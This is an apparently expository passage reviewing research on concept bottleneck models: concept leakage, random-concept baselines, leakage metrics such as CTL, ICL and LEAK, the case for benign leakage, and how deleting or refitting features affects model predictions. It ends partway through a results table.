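Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage as a sign that the concept list probably needs revising, if soft scores predict the label much better than hard ones. They imagine a shop whose customers buy only acidic grapefruit and small apples. About half of each fruit sells, so "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" don't help predict sales. An expert who investigated could replace them with "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple", which predict sales perfectly.

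### Scores that do not depend on the part they name

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) had already found leakage in jointly trained models. They trained x-ray models that each used only one of the ten clinical concepts, and compared the models' errors with those of a predictor given the concept's true value. The table gives the typical error in the arthritis grade for two of the single concepts and for all ten together.

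| Concepts available | True values | Joint | Sequential | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 only | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Concept 10 only | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| All ten | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

With concept 10 alone, the joint model did almost as well as with all ten concepts, although the true value of concept 10 predicted the grade poorly. The model's score for concept 10 had become an estimate of the grade. The sequential model also did slightly better than the true value for nine of the ten concepts and equally well for the other, which fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that sequential training leaks too. Margeloiu and colleagues nonetheless concluded that sequential training avoids leakage, because its errors were close to those from the true values.

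Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a score. On the bird photographs, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods used to make the maps highlighted the leg. The models had predicted these concepts correctly in those images. They warn that saliency methods may not suit concept models, so the maps alone are weak evidence. A later study, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), used a different saliency method and found that models could predict a concept about a part of the bird that was not visible in the photograph. The bird's eye often strongly influenced unrelated concepts.

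The independently trained model had the same problem, so training on the label cannot be the only cause. A likely reason is that every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so anything that identifies the species, such as the shape of the head, also predicts the colour of the legs. Saralajew and colleagues found that these shared labels matched what annotators recorded for each photograph only about 82% of the time. An encoder whose scores reflected only what was visible would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82%. A much higher accuracy means that the encoder is inferring some concepts from the species.

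Saralajew and colleagues also tested this without saliency maps. When they covered the part of the bird that a concept refers to, a concept embedding model's scores barely changed. They then built encoders that computed each score from one small patch of the image. A classifier's accuracy from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, not far above the 37.5% achievable from the annotators' records, so most of the extra information had come from elsewhere in the image. Even so, the patch-based scores for body, wing and tail concepts often depended on the head.

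If the "curved beak" score in practice tracks the species, a person who corrects the score after looking at the beak also changes the evidence about the species.

### Random words as concepts

Many recent systems generate their concepts automatically. A large language model such as GPT-3 lists visual attributes for each class, and CLIP scores each image against each attribute. These systems are often accurate, and developers may take this as a sign that the attributes are good.

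In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues replaced the GPT-3 attributes for the bird photographs with phrases of one to five words picked at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the random words were just as accurate. With 256 they were nearly as good, but with 64 their accuracy dropped sharply. They also tried phrases with similar meanings, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", which did worse than random words when there were many phrases and better when there were few.

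The explanation is the same as for Wang and Paschke's random phrases. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the image, so 512 sufficiently different scores give 512 equations that can be solved for those 512 numbers. Random phrases tend to have very different weights, but phrases about wing colour have similar weights, so each additional one adds less information.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version. Suppose a classifier applies weights *w* directly to a representation of *d* numbers, and a second classifier has to imitate it using only *k* random concepts. The average squared error of the best imitation is at most

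*v* × (1 − *k*/*d*) × (sum of the squares of *w*),

where *v* is the largest variance of the representation in any direction. With 512 numbers, 128 random concepts cut this limit by a quarter, and 512 bring it to zero.

In practice, fewer may be enough. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that the representations of real images probably vary in far fewer than *d* independent ways. If they vary in only *m* ways and the relationships are linear, *m* random concepts can reconstruct the original prediction exactly. This could explain why Yan and colleagues lost so little by halving the number of random phrases. On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that several widely used sets of named concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random ones.

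The model's design also matters. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) note that many recent systems use a linear encoder followed by a linear label predictor. Two linear steps are equivalent to one, so the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier applied to the image representation. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, such models reached over 85% accuracy whether the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

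When Tapli and colleagues then added a non-linear step to the encoder, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points compared with relevant ones. The non-linear step makes the choice of concepts matter, but it does not prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues' digit encoder was also non-linear, yet it leaked, and Tapli and colleagues say their own most accurate models still need checking.

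Wang and Paschke instead arrange the decisions in a tree, with separate concepts at each branching point. They show that random concepts must preserve enough information at every branching point, so a tree with ten branching points needs roughly ten times as many random concepts as a single bottleneck. With a fixed number of concepts, random ones therefore fail sooner in a tree.

*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports another well-known result about random words, using a method that trains no label predictor. The method compares an image with phrases such as "a waffle, which has a round shape" and averages the similarities for each class. With random words or characters in place of the descriptions, average accuracy over eight datasets was 58.57%, against 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 57.34% with a standard prompt containing only the class name.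 Every phrase still contained the class name, so the random text did not have to carry any information about the image. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over many versions of the phrase. The result suggests that the descriptions' meaning contributed little, but it isn't evidence of leakage.

### Limiting the number of concepts

Random concepts do well only in large numbers, so Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models that use the same small number of concepts. Their measure, the *number of effective concepts*, is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. They recommend reporting accuracy when this number is five, since a person can easily check five concepts.

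They also built their own model, VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to find each concept in the training images and drops any concept the detector never finds. The table compares the accuracy of VLG-CBM, random concepts, and an earlier method, LF-CBM, at five effective concepts. LF-CBM learns its concept scores from CLIP.

| Dataset and image network | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
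| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In the first three rows, the limit separates meaningful concepts from random ones. In the last row, random concepts beat LF-CBM by 15 points and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM. The limit applies to each class separately, so each of the 200 species could use its own five of the 512 random concepts. A network that already separates the species well may need only a few random directions to tell them apart. A low number of effective concepts therefore does not show that the concepts mean anything, and the random baseline is still necessary.

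Any limit on the number of concepts has to apply during training. Many tools instead train a model with many concepts, then shorten the explanation by displaying only the five with the largest weights. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs by deleting all the other weights. The remaining five concepts gave a different prediction from the full model for 49% of images with LF-CBM, and for 81% and 98% with two other methods. With VLG-CBM, which they had trained to use five concepts per class, only 0.12% of predictions changed.

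Even a short list of concepts can mislead if the scores do not track the concepts they are named for. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for images with and without a concept, and found that the images without it scored higher in 40–50% of cases. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested several models, including VLG-CBM, that learn their concepts from systems like CLIP. These models often predicted the right label from poor concepts, and label accuracy was not strongly related to concept quality.

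Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that a label predictor's high accuracy can hide the problem. They used artificial images of single objects in 36 classes, where shape, colour and texture determine the class by a known rule. VLG-CBM's label predictor classified almost every image correctly. When they replaced it with the correct rule and kept the same concept scores, accuracy fell to 4%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. The scores contained enough information to identify the class, but the label predictor had learned to use them in ways that did not match their names.

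This is an unusually hard test for VLG-CBM, because the object detector had learned from natural photographs and the images were simple shapes on a white background. The kind of error mattered more than the number of errors. When the researchers gave LF-CBM the true concept labels with 25% random noise, the correct rule still reached 98%, because random mistakes largely cancel out during training. The detector's mistakes were consistent, so the concept scores reproduced them and the label predictor learned to compensate for them.

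## Detecting leakage and deciding whether to remove it

Leakage can leave label accuracy and concept accuracy unchanged, so researchers have designed separate measures for it. Parisini and colleagues measure two kinds. *Concepts-task leakage* occurs when a concept score carries more information about the label than the concept's true value does. *Interconcept leakage* occurs when two concept scores carry more information about each other than the concepts' true values do.

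### The two leakage scores

Let *c*ᵢ be the true value of concept *i*, *ĉ*ᵢ the model's score for it, and *Y* the label. The concepts-task leakage score, or CTL, is

CTLᵢ = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *Y*)) / *H*(*Y*).

Dividing by the label's entropy keeps the result between 0 and 1. A negative difference counts as 0 because it means the model has learned the concept badly, not that the score leaks. For the soft "bone spur" score of the eight invented arthritis patients, the CTL is (1 − 0.19) / 1, or 0.81.

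The interconcept leakage score, or ICL, compares concepts *i* and *j*:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *ĉ*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*ĉ*ᵢ) *H*(*ĉ*ⱼ)) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*c*ᵢ) *H*(*c*ⱼ))).

If two true concepts are unrelated but their scores are copies of each other, the ICL is 1. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs. A reviewer can also use the values for single concepts to see which concepts are risky to correct.

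Parisini and colleagues call one model leakier than another only if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher and the other is lower, the comparison is undecided. Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same names for its scores but divides both parts of the ICL by the entropies of the predicted scores.

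The CTL is a net figure, so it can understate leakage. The rules of mutual information give

*I*(*ĉ*; *Y*) − *I*(*c*; *Y*) = *I*(*ĉ*; *Y* | *c*) − *I*(*c*; *Y* | *ĉ*).

Here *I*(*ĉ*; *Y* | *c*) is the information the score gives about the label beyond the concept's true value, which is leakage in the strict sense. The other term, *I*(*c*; *Y* | *ĉ*), is the information about the label that the score has lost through the encoder's mistakes. Suppose a "tumour grade" score is often wrong about the grade but also carries information about whether the cancer has spread. If the two terms are equal, the CTL is 0, even though a clinician who corrects the grade will overwrite the information about spread.

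A stricter definition of leakage therefore uses the conditional term directly, conditioning on all the true concepts at once. The resulting quantity, *I*(*Ĉ*; *Y* | *C*), counts only information that the listed concepts don't supply. This definition fails on the bird photographs with shared species labels, because those labels leave nothing for the scores to add, so the quantity is zero for every model.

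### Comparing the scores with failed corrections

Parisini and colleagues checked their scores against *intervention loss*, which measures how badly a model responds when someone corrects all its concepts:

intervention loss = accuracy of a new label predictor trained on the true concepts − accuracy of the model's own label predictor when it receives the true concepts.

In the pair of 3D-shape models described earlier, the losses were 0.000 and 0.674. Another pair used a small numerical dataset and the same λ of 5. One model passed its label predictor probabilities, and the other passed *logits*, the unsquashed totals that the previous section called *t*. The two models had nearly the same task accuracy (99.0% and 99.1%) and concept accuracy (99.3% and 99.5%), but the losses were 0.000 for probabilities and 0.301 for logits. In each pair, the model that scored worse for leakage also responded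 worse to corrections.

A high intervention loss is strong evidence of leakage, but a loss of zero does not rule it out. Suppose the label predictor gets all eight patients right because it has learned that scores of 0.9 and 0.4 mean severe arthritis and scores of 0.6 and 0.1 mean mild. If someone replaces the scores with the true values, and the predictor treats 1 like 0.9 and 0 like 0.1, it gets six right. A new predictor trained on the true values also gets six right, so the intervention loss is zero even though the CTL is 0.81.

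To test the scores more widely, the researchers trained at least 60 models in each of eight settings and calculated each measure's correlation with intervention loss, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Data | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, concepts weakly related | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Numerical, concepts strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 2D shapes, concepts unrelated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
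| 2D shapes, concepts related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes, concepts unrelated | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes, concepts related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The oracle impurity score is an older measure of how well the score for one concept predicts the true value of another, using a small neural network trained for each pair of concepts. It does not use the label, so it cannot measure concepts-task leakage. It was also clearly positive for independently trained models with hard scores, which should not leak at all, while the CTL and ICL were close to zero for those models.

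The CTL did better than the older measure in all eight settings. The evidence for the ICL is weaker, because the older measure slightly beat it in three of them. Even the CTL leaves much of the variation in intervention loss unexplained. A correlation of 0.84 accounts for about 70% of the variation, and the correlation of 0.49 on skin lesions accounts for about a quarter. The models differed mainly in λ and in whether they used probabilities or logits, so the results are weaker evidence about leakage from other sources.

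### What causes leakage

Parisini and colleagues used the two scores to study four causes of leakage. The first is weak concept supervision (a low λ in joint training). Raising λ reduced leakage, but only down to a minimum that depended on the type of model. When λ was above about 10, training often became unreliable. On the numerical data, only three of five runs passed 90% task accuracy at λ = 10, 20 or 50, and on the 3D shapes leakage rose again. Saralajew and colleagues saw the effect of the task loss directly in bird models that compute each concept score from a small image patch. When they added joint training on the species, the accuracy of a classifier using the scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

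Leakage also increases when scores can carry more information than the concept requires, as soft scores do for yes-or-no concepts. Logits leaked more than probabilities even at the best value of λ.

Missing concepts also cause leakage. The researchers removed some concepts from each of five datasets, which lowered the accuracy achievable from the true concepts from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. Leakage was higher with the reduced set of concepts in 14 of 15 comparisons. When λ was low, models trained on the reduced set stayed about as accurate as those trained on the full set, so a developer who checked only task accuracy would not have noticed the leakage.

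The remaining cause is a label predictor that is too simple for the task. For example, a linear predictor cannot compute the XOR of two concepts, but joint training can change the scores so that a weighted sum of them gives the right answer. In experiments with rules that a linear predictor could not fully learn, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons, and a high λ usually did not offset the increase. Developers often choose a linear predictor so that people can read its weights, but the scores those weights multiply may no longer mean what their names suggest.

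An incomplete concept list and an overly simple predictor both lower the accuracy of predictions made from the true concepts and increase leakage. To tell these problems apart, Parisini and colleagues recommend training several predictors on the true concepts before building the model, starting with a linear one. If a more flexible predictor does much better, the linear one was too simple. If none does well enough, the list is probably incomplete.

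### When a low leakage score is misleading

Debole and colleagues measure leakage with classifiers instead of estimates of mutual information. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each number ℓ, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the ℓ weakest concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. The gap is the difference in F1, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that allows for uneven classes. Then

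LEAK = average of max(0, gap) / (1 − average F1 from the true values).

Concepts with little bearing on the label should not predict it well, so a large gap suggests that their scores carry other information. The researchers tested this on celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. LEAK was 0.41 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.92 for VLG-CBM. In the standard model, "big lips" and "bald" appeared to leak most.

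These figures measure how much of the possible improvement over the true concepts the scores achieved, so they do not mean that 41% or 92% of the information leaked. If the true values gave an average F1 of 0.90 and the scores gave 0.99, LEAK would be 0.90, although the scores raised F1 by only 0.09.

LEAK can also be low for reasons other than faithful concept scores. VLG-CBM had a LEAK of only 0.06 on the 3D shapes, but its label predictions were close to random, so its concept scores had little information to leak. On the birds, LF-CBM had a LEAK of 0.01, although its concept scores were poor and it identified species almost as well as the standard model. This is probably because the true concept labels already determine the species, so the model's concept scores can hardly predict it any better. Schmalwasser and colleagues make the related point that, in models built on pretrained networks,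 scores can fail to match their concepts without any leakage, and scores from a faithful encoder can still leak.

All these measures examine the concept scores, so they reveal little about a model that bypasses them. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, give a clear example. They built a benchmark in which models sort images of fictional robots into two types by the shape of their body parts. Because the researchers wrote the rule themselves, they know exactly which concepts matter. They calculated the CTL and ICL for four kinds of model, with one training run each:

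| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model's concept scores show almost no leakage because the model does not use them to predict the label until someone corrects a concept. Before then, it predicts the label from an encoding of the image.

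Concept embedding models have a similar problem because their label predictor uses a vector of unnamed numbers for each concept. When Parisini and colleagues increased concept supervision in these models, leakage in the displayed probabilities fell, but the vectors held more information about other concepts. Anyone who measured only the probabilities would have concluded that the model was improving.

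### Giving a model its own answers

Skirzyński and colleagues also used a test that measures reliance directly. They intervened on each model by supplying its own concept predictions, rounded to present or absent, instead of the true values. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so a model that relies only on whether each concept is present should keep the same accuracy. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots where they intervened. The human-style concepts are the ones annotators would list after seeing a sample of robots. For the last two columns, CLIP labelled the same concepts automatically.

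| Model | Human-style, own answers | Human-style, true values | CLIP-labelled, own answers | CLIP-labelled, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | +27.7 | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Concept embedding | −18.0 | +9.3 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Probabilistic | −17.7 | −6.7 | −13.8 | −9.7 |
| Energy-based | −6.0 | +3.5 | −44.5 | −43.2 |

With CLIP's labels, the energy-based model lost about 44 points when it had to use its own stated concepts, so the test exposes the bypass that the CTL and ICL did not detect. With human-style concepts, the standard model's CTL was above zero, but it lost nothing when it had to use its own rounded answers. This suggests that its scores carried some extra information that its label predictor did not need. The test can disagree with the CTL because it measures what the model loses when the extra information is removed, rather than what the scores carry.

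The same pattern appeared in real images. On skin-lesion photographs, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model trained on clinicians' annotations from 69.0% to 83.8%. A model whose concepts were labelled by CLIP started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image, and ended at 68.8% after all of them. On images of 25 bird species, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of the model trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered that of the CLIP-labelled model from 84.8% to 44.5%. The bird figures come from a single run, but a 40-point drop is hard to attribute to chance. Before any corrections, the CLIP-labelled bird model was more than twice as accurate as the other, so a developer comparing only those figures would have chosen it.

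### Rounding the scores

The most direct remedy is to use hard (rounded) scores and train the label predictor independently, on true concepts. The independent training also matters because it keeps the label predictor from learning to use the encoder's typical mistakes as clues to the label.

Removing leakage lowers accuracy, especially when concepts are missing. For the robots, the human-style list covered only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. The researchers corrected every listed concept, but this could not supply the missing shapes, and the standard model still correctly classified only 77% of the robots with those shapes, compared with 92% of the rest.

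Rounding may also remove less leakage than it seems to. Saralajew and colleagues trained a classifier to identify bird species from a standard model's concept scores. Rounding the scores lowered the classifier's accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1% when the model had learned from annotations of individual photographs, but only from 69.0% to 68.5% when it had learned from labels shared by a whole species. Each rounded score carries at most one bit, but there are 112 of them, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than eight bits. An encoder that recognises the species from the bird's head can output the pattern of present and absent concepts for that species, and rounding leaves the pattern intact.

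Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed a method in 2022 meant to recover some of the accuracy that hard scores lose. The model predicts the concepts one after another, so each prediction can use the earlier ones, since a bird with a black wing, for example, is more likely to have a black tail. A version for incomplete concept lists adds a side channel. Parisini and colleagues expect that modelling the relationships between concepts will reduce interconcept leakage, but they warn that it does not prevent concepts-task leakage unless the model also rounds its scores.

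### Moving the extra information into a side channel

A side channel carries the missing information separately, so in principle each named score can represent only the concept it is named for. Parisini and colleagues warn that the model may then rely so heavily on the channel that it works like an ordinary network and makes little use of the concepts.

Concept embedding models can leak a lot of information. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier results in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts from training left task accuracy essentially unchanged. In the test described earlier, when Saralajew and colleagues covered the relevant part of the bird, the concept scores barely moved, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for those changes.

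Extra information does not always help either. In the robot experiments, the concept embedding model's vectors recorded the unfamiliar foot shapes. A classifier trained on robots with those feet could use the vectors to distinguish pointed feet from flat ones with about 99% accuracy or better, but one trained on familiar robots was only 30% to 90% accurate, depending on the run. The model's own label predictor had also learned only from familiar robots and made little use of the information. Even after perfect corrections, none of the four models exceeded an ordinary network's 88%.

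Parisini and colleagues consider a task unsuitable for a concept-based model if the concept list is incomplete and nobody can annotate the missing concepts. But they say some leakage in soft scores may be tolerable when supervision is strong and the model depends mainly on the concepts.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the same problem but proposes keeping leakage that does not interfere with corrections, and calls it *benign leakage*. The argument is that a model without leakage will usually be less accurate than it could be, so people will not use it.

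The definition splits each concept's representation into two parts. An intervention overwrites the part that represents the concept, *C̄*ᵢ, and leaves the rest, *R*ᵢ, unchanged. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold.

*Sufficiency* requires that the leftover parts together, *R*, supply everything about the label that the true concepts lack:

*I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*).

*Localisation* requires that each concept part contributes as much about the label as the true concept would:

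*I*(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, all other representations) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | all other true concepts).

In the cancer example, a model with benign leakage would keep the tumour's grade in the "tumour grade" score and store information about spread in a separate unnamed number. A clinician could correct the grade without changing the information about spread. If the unnamed number also encoded the grade, the "tumour grade" score would add no information and localisation would fail.

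To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. The term is the task loss that the model incurs when every predicted concept is replaced with its true value. Given the true concepts *C* and the leftover parts *R*, the lowest loss that any label predictor can reach is the remaining uncertainty about the label:

*H*(*Y* | *C*, *R*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*).

The data determine *H*(*Y* | *C*), so training can lower this loss only by increasing *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*), which is the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that interventions do not change *R* and that the label predictor is flexible enough. The term adds only about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model. As its weight grows very large, training approaches independent training.

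The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model had 22 named scores, 500 unnamed numbers and a linear label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga trained it with the new term and compared it with an independently trained model that had only the 22 scores.

| | Leaky model with the new term | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
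| Concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The leaky model was far more accurate, predicted the concepts about equally well, and improved when someone corrected its concept predictions. Without the new term, the same design had barely responded to corrections.

To check whether the two models used the concepts in similar ways, Espinosa Zarlenga also counted how many of the five largest weights for each species the two label predictors had in common. The average was 4.31 out of five. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the term shared only 2.01 with the independent model. The leaky predictor had 522 inputs, so an overlap of 4.31 is far above chance.

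Results on four other tasks supported using the term, provided that interventions leave the leaked information in place. When Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 9 of 85 animal concepts, joint models with ordinary soft scores started out more accurate than independent ones but lost accuracy as concepts were corrected. Those models could store the extra information only in the scores, so each correction erased some of it.

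### How much the reader does not see

The leaky model's species accuracy is 25.7 percentage points higher than the independent model's, so for at least a quarter of the birds, the leaky model was right and the independent model was wrong. The main difference between the models is 500 unnamed numbers. The 22 displayed concepts looked about the same in both.

The overlap in weights is weak evidence about this. The largest weights mostly belong to named concepts, but most of the small weights are on unnamed numbers, and many small weights can add up to more than the large ones, as Srivastava and colleagues' deletions showed. Debot and Marra's test, which neutralises the side channel and counts the unchanged predictions, would be more informative.

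Missing concepts may not explain the whole gap either. A label predictor that Parisini and colleagues trained on the true values of 22 bird concepts, from a similarly reduced list, reached 83.6%. Their predictor was more flexible than Espinosa Zarlenga's, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the independent model's 47.61% is low largely because its encoder gets concepts wrong, and that the unnamed numbers partly make up for those errors. If so, the leaky model may display a wrong concept and still predict the right species, because the unnamed numbers contain better evidence. The explanation would then be wrong about a concept as well as incomplete.

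The argument for localisation is also less secure than the argument for sufficiency. A side channel that encoded the species would satisfy sufficiency and minimise the new training term, but the concepts would contribute nothing. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training avoids this because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions, and using a concept that is already supplied is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this idea, an ordinary network trained with the term, but never trained to predict concepts, came to use 22 arbitrarily chosen units as if they were the concepts, with an average AUC of about 81%. The idea is still a hypothesis, so a developer would need to test each model.

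A model can respond well to corrections and still leak information about the label. A concept embedding model computes two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, the vector matching the true value carried more information about the label than the other vector did. Correcting the concept therefore gave the label predictor more information about the label as well as the right concept value. These models can have an intervention loss of zero despite severe leakage. The 22 named scores in Espinosa Zarlenga's model are single numbers, so this problem does not affect them, but it weakens the evidence from concept embedding models.

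Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections less reliable when the data change and may help a model exploit misleading patterns, such as a hospital's mark on an x-ray, but replies that all neural networks have this weakness. That is true, but many people choose a concept bottleneck because it limits which patterns can affect the predicted label, and a large side channel removes that limit.

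### Whether partial explanations are good enough

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that partial explanations are still useful despite the missing information, since experts also often give only some of their reasons. When the list is incomplete, a model without leakage offers at best the same partial explanation and makes many more mistakes, so on this view there is little reason to prefer it.

The argument is persuasive for someone who mainly wants correct answers and a way to contribute what they know. A birdwatcher who can see the wing colour benefits from a model that uses it correctly, whatever else the model relies on. In medicine, an extra 26 correct diagnoses in every 100 would be hard to give up for a tidier explanation.

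It is weaker for someone who needs to check the model's reasons. The independent model's 22 scores determine its prediction, and anyone with the scores and the weights can recompute it. Espinosa Zarlenga says that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing, but here the scores only fail to fully explain why the bird belongs to its species. An auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on something improper can learn more from the less accurate independent model, because the auditor can see everything that reaches its label predictor. The auditor still needs to check that each score measures what its name describes.

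Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, but want developers to identify where the additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. If the model has an explicit side channel, a developer could do part of this for every case by showing two predictions, one from the full model and one with the channel held at a neutral value. If the predictions agree, the named concepts are enough to support the answer; otherwise, the reader knows that the answer depends on something the explanation leaves out.

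## Deleting concepts and simplifying models by hand

A reviewer who finds that a model relies on an improper or irrelevant concept will usually want to delete that concept. The effect of deleting it depends partly on whether the developer then *refits* the model, that is, retrains the remaining weights on the same data. A model that adds two features shows why.

### What refitting does to the remaining weights

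Suppose an outcome is

*y* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂,

with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2. Both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are correlated: when *x*₁ is one unit higher, *x*₂ is on average δ = 0.6 units higher. So *x*₂ = 0.6*x*₁ + *u*, where *u* is the part of *x*₂ that *x*₁ cannot predict. Putting this into the first equation gives

*y* = (β₁ + β₂δ)*x*₁ + β₂*u* = 2.2*x*₁ + 2*u*.

If a reviewer deletes *x*₂ and changes nothing else, the model loses the entire 2*x*₂ term. If the developer then refits the model, the weight on *x*₁ rises from 1 to 2.2 and the model loses only 2*u*. The remaining feature, *x*₁, is now a *substitute feature*, one that correlates with the deleted feature and takes over part of its role.

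| Model | Weight on *x*₁ | Average squared error | Average difference in prediction between cases one unit apart on *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| *x*₂ deleted | 1 | 4.00 | 0.6 |
| *x*₂ deleted, then refitted | 2.2 | 2.56 | 1.32 |

Refitting reduces the error by 36% (δ²) but more than doubles the remaining link between the prediction and the deleted feature. If *x*₂ recorded race and *x*₁ described a person's neighbourhood, two people from the same neighbourhood would now get the same prediction whatever their race. But the average gap between racial groups would still be about half its original size, and the explanation would include only neighbourhoods.

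The result depends on δ. If the two features are unrelated, refitting doesn't change the weight on *x*₁, and the deleted signal is lost. If they are identical, the weight on *x*₁ becomes 3 and accuracy doesn't fall at all, because the model still uses the same information under another name. Refitting can also change the sign of a weight. With β₂ = −2, the weight on *x*₁ would move from 1 to −0.2, and a feature that used to raise the prediction would appear to lower it. In a model with many features, the deleted signal can spread over dozens of substitutes, each of which changes too little for a reader to notice. In a concept bottleneck model, retraining the encoder can also bring the signal back as leakage.

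Deleting a feature can harm a model even when the feature adds no information. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies models with more features than training examples. In its simplest case, two core features determine the outcome, *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, and a third feature, *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂, is redundant. The single training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2.

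Many sets of weights fit this example, and training tends to find the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without *s*, those weights are 2 on *z*₁ and 0 on *z*₂. With *s*, they are 1 on *z*₁ and 1 on *s*. Since *s* includes α*z*₂, the second model in effect gives *z*₂ a weight of α. The correct weight on *z*₂ is 2, so for any α between 0 and 4, deleting *s* makes the model worse on new cases where *z*₂ varies.

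They also considered two spurious features that both equal 1 in the training example. The smallest weights that fit are then 2/3 on *z*₁ and 2/3 on each spurious feature. Deleting one spurious feature raises the weight on the other to 1. They found the same effect in a network that predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. Removing hair colour made the network less robust to changes in whether the person wore earrings.

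### Edits that improved models

Several studies have nevertheless improved models by deleting concepts. They differ in how much the people choosing the deletions knew beforehand.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues first tested editing on tasks where they knew which concept would mislead the model. They used MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what else appears in them, to build ten tasks in which one class looked different in training and testing. In one task, every training image of a table also contained a dog, but no test image of a table did. Without retraining, they set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. Edits like this raised average accuracy over the ten tasks from 65.6% to 68.6%. Deleting a large positive weight also lowers the score for "table" relative to other classes, so they scaled up the remaining weights to compensate, which raised accuracy to 75.0%.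 Retraining on images like those in the test gave 85.9%.

In the same test on models with the side channel described earlier, deletion with rescaling raised accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 9.3 without the channel. The gain was probably smaller because the channel still carried information about the dog.

In a second experiment, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers chose the deletions. For each of nine tasks, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. Nobody told them what the spurious concept was or how accurate the model was. They deleted an average of 3.65 concepts in about 34 seconds.

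| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Same number of concepts, chosen at random | 60.4% |
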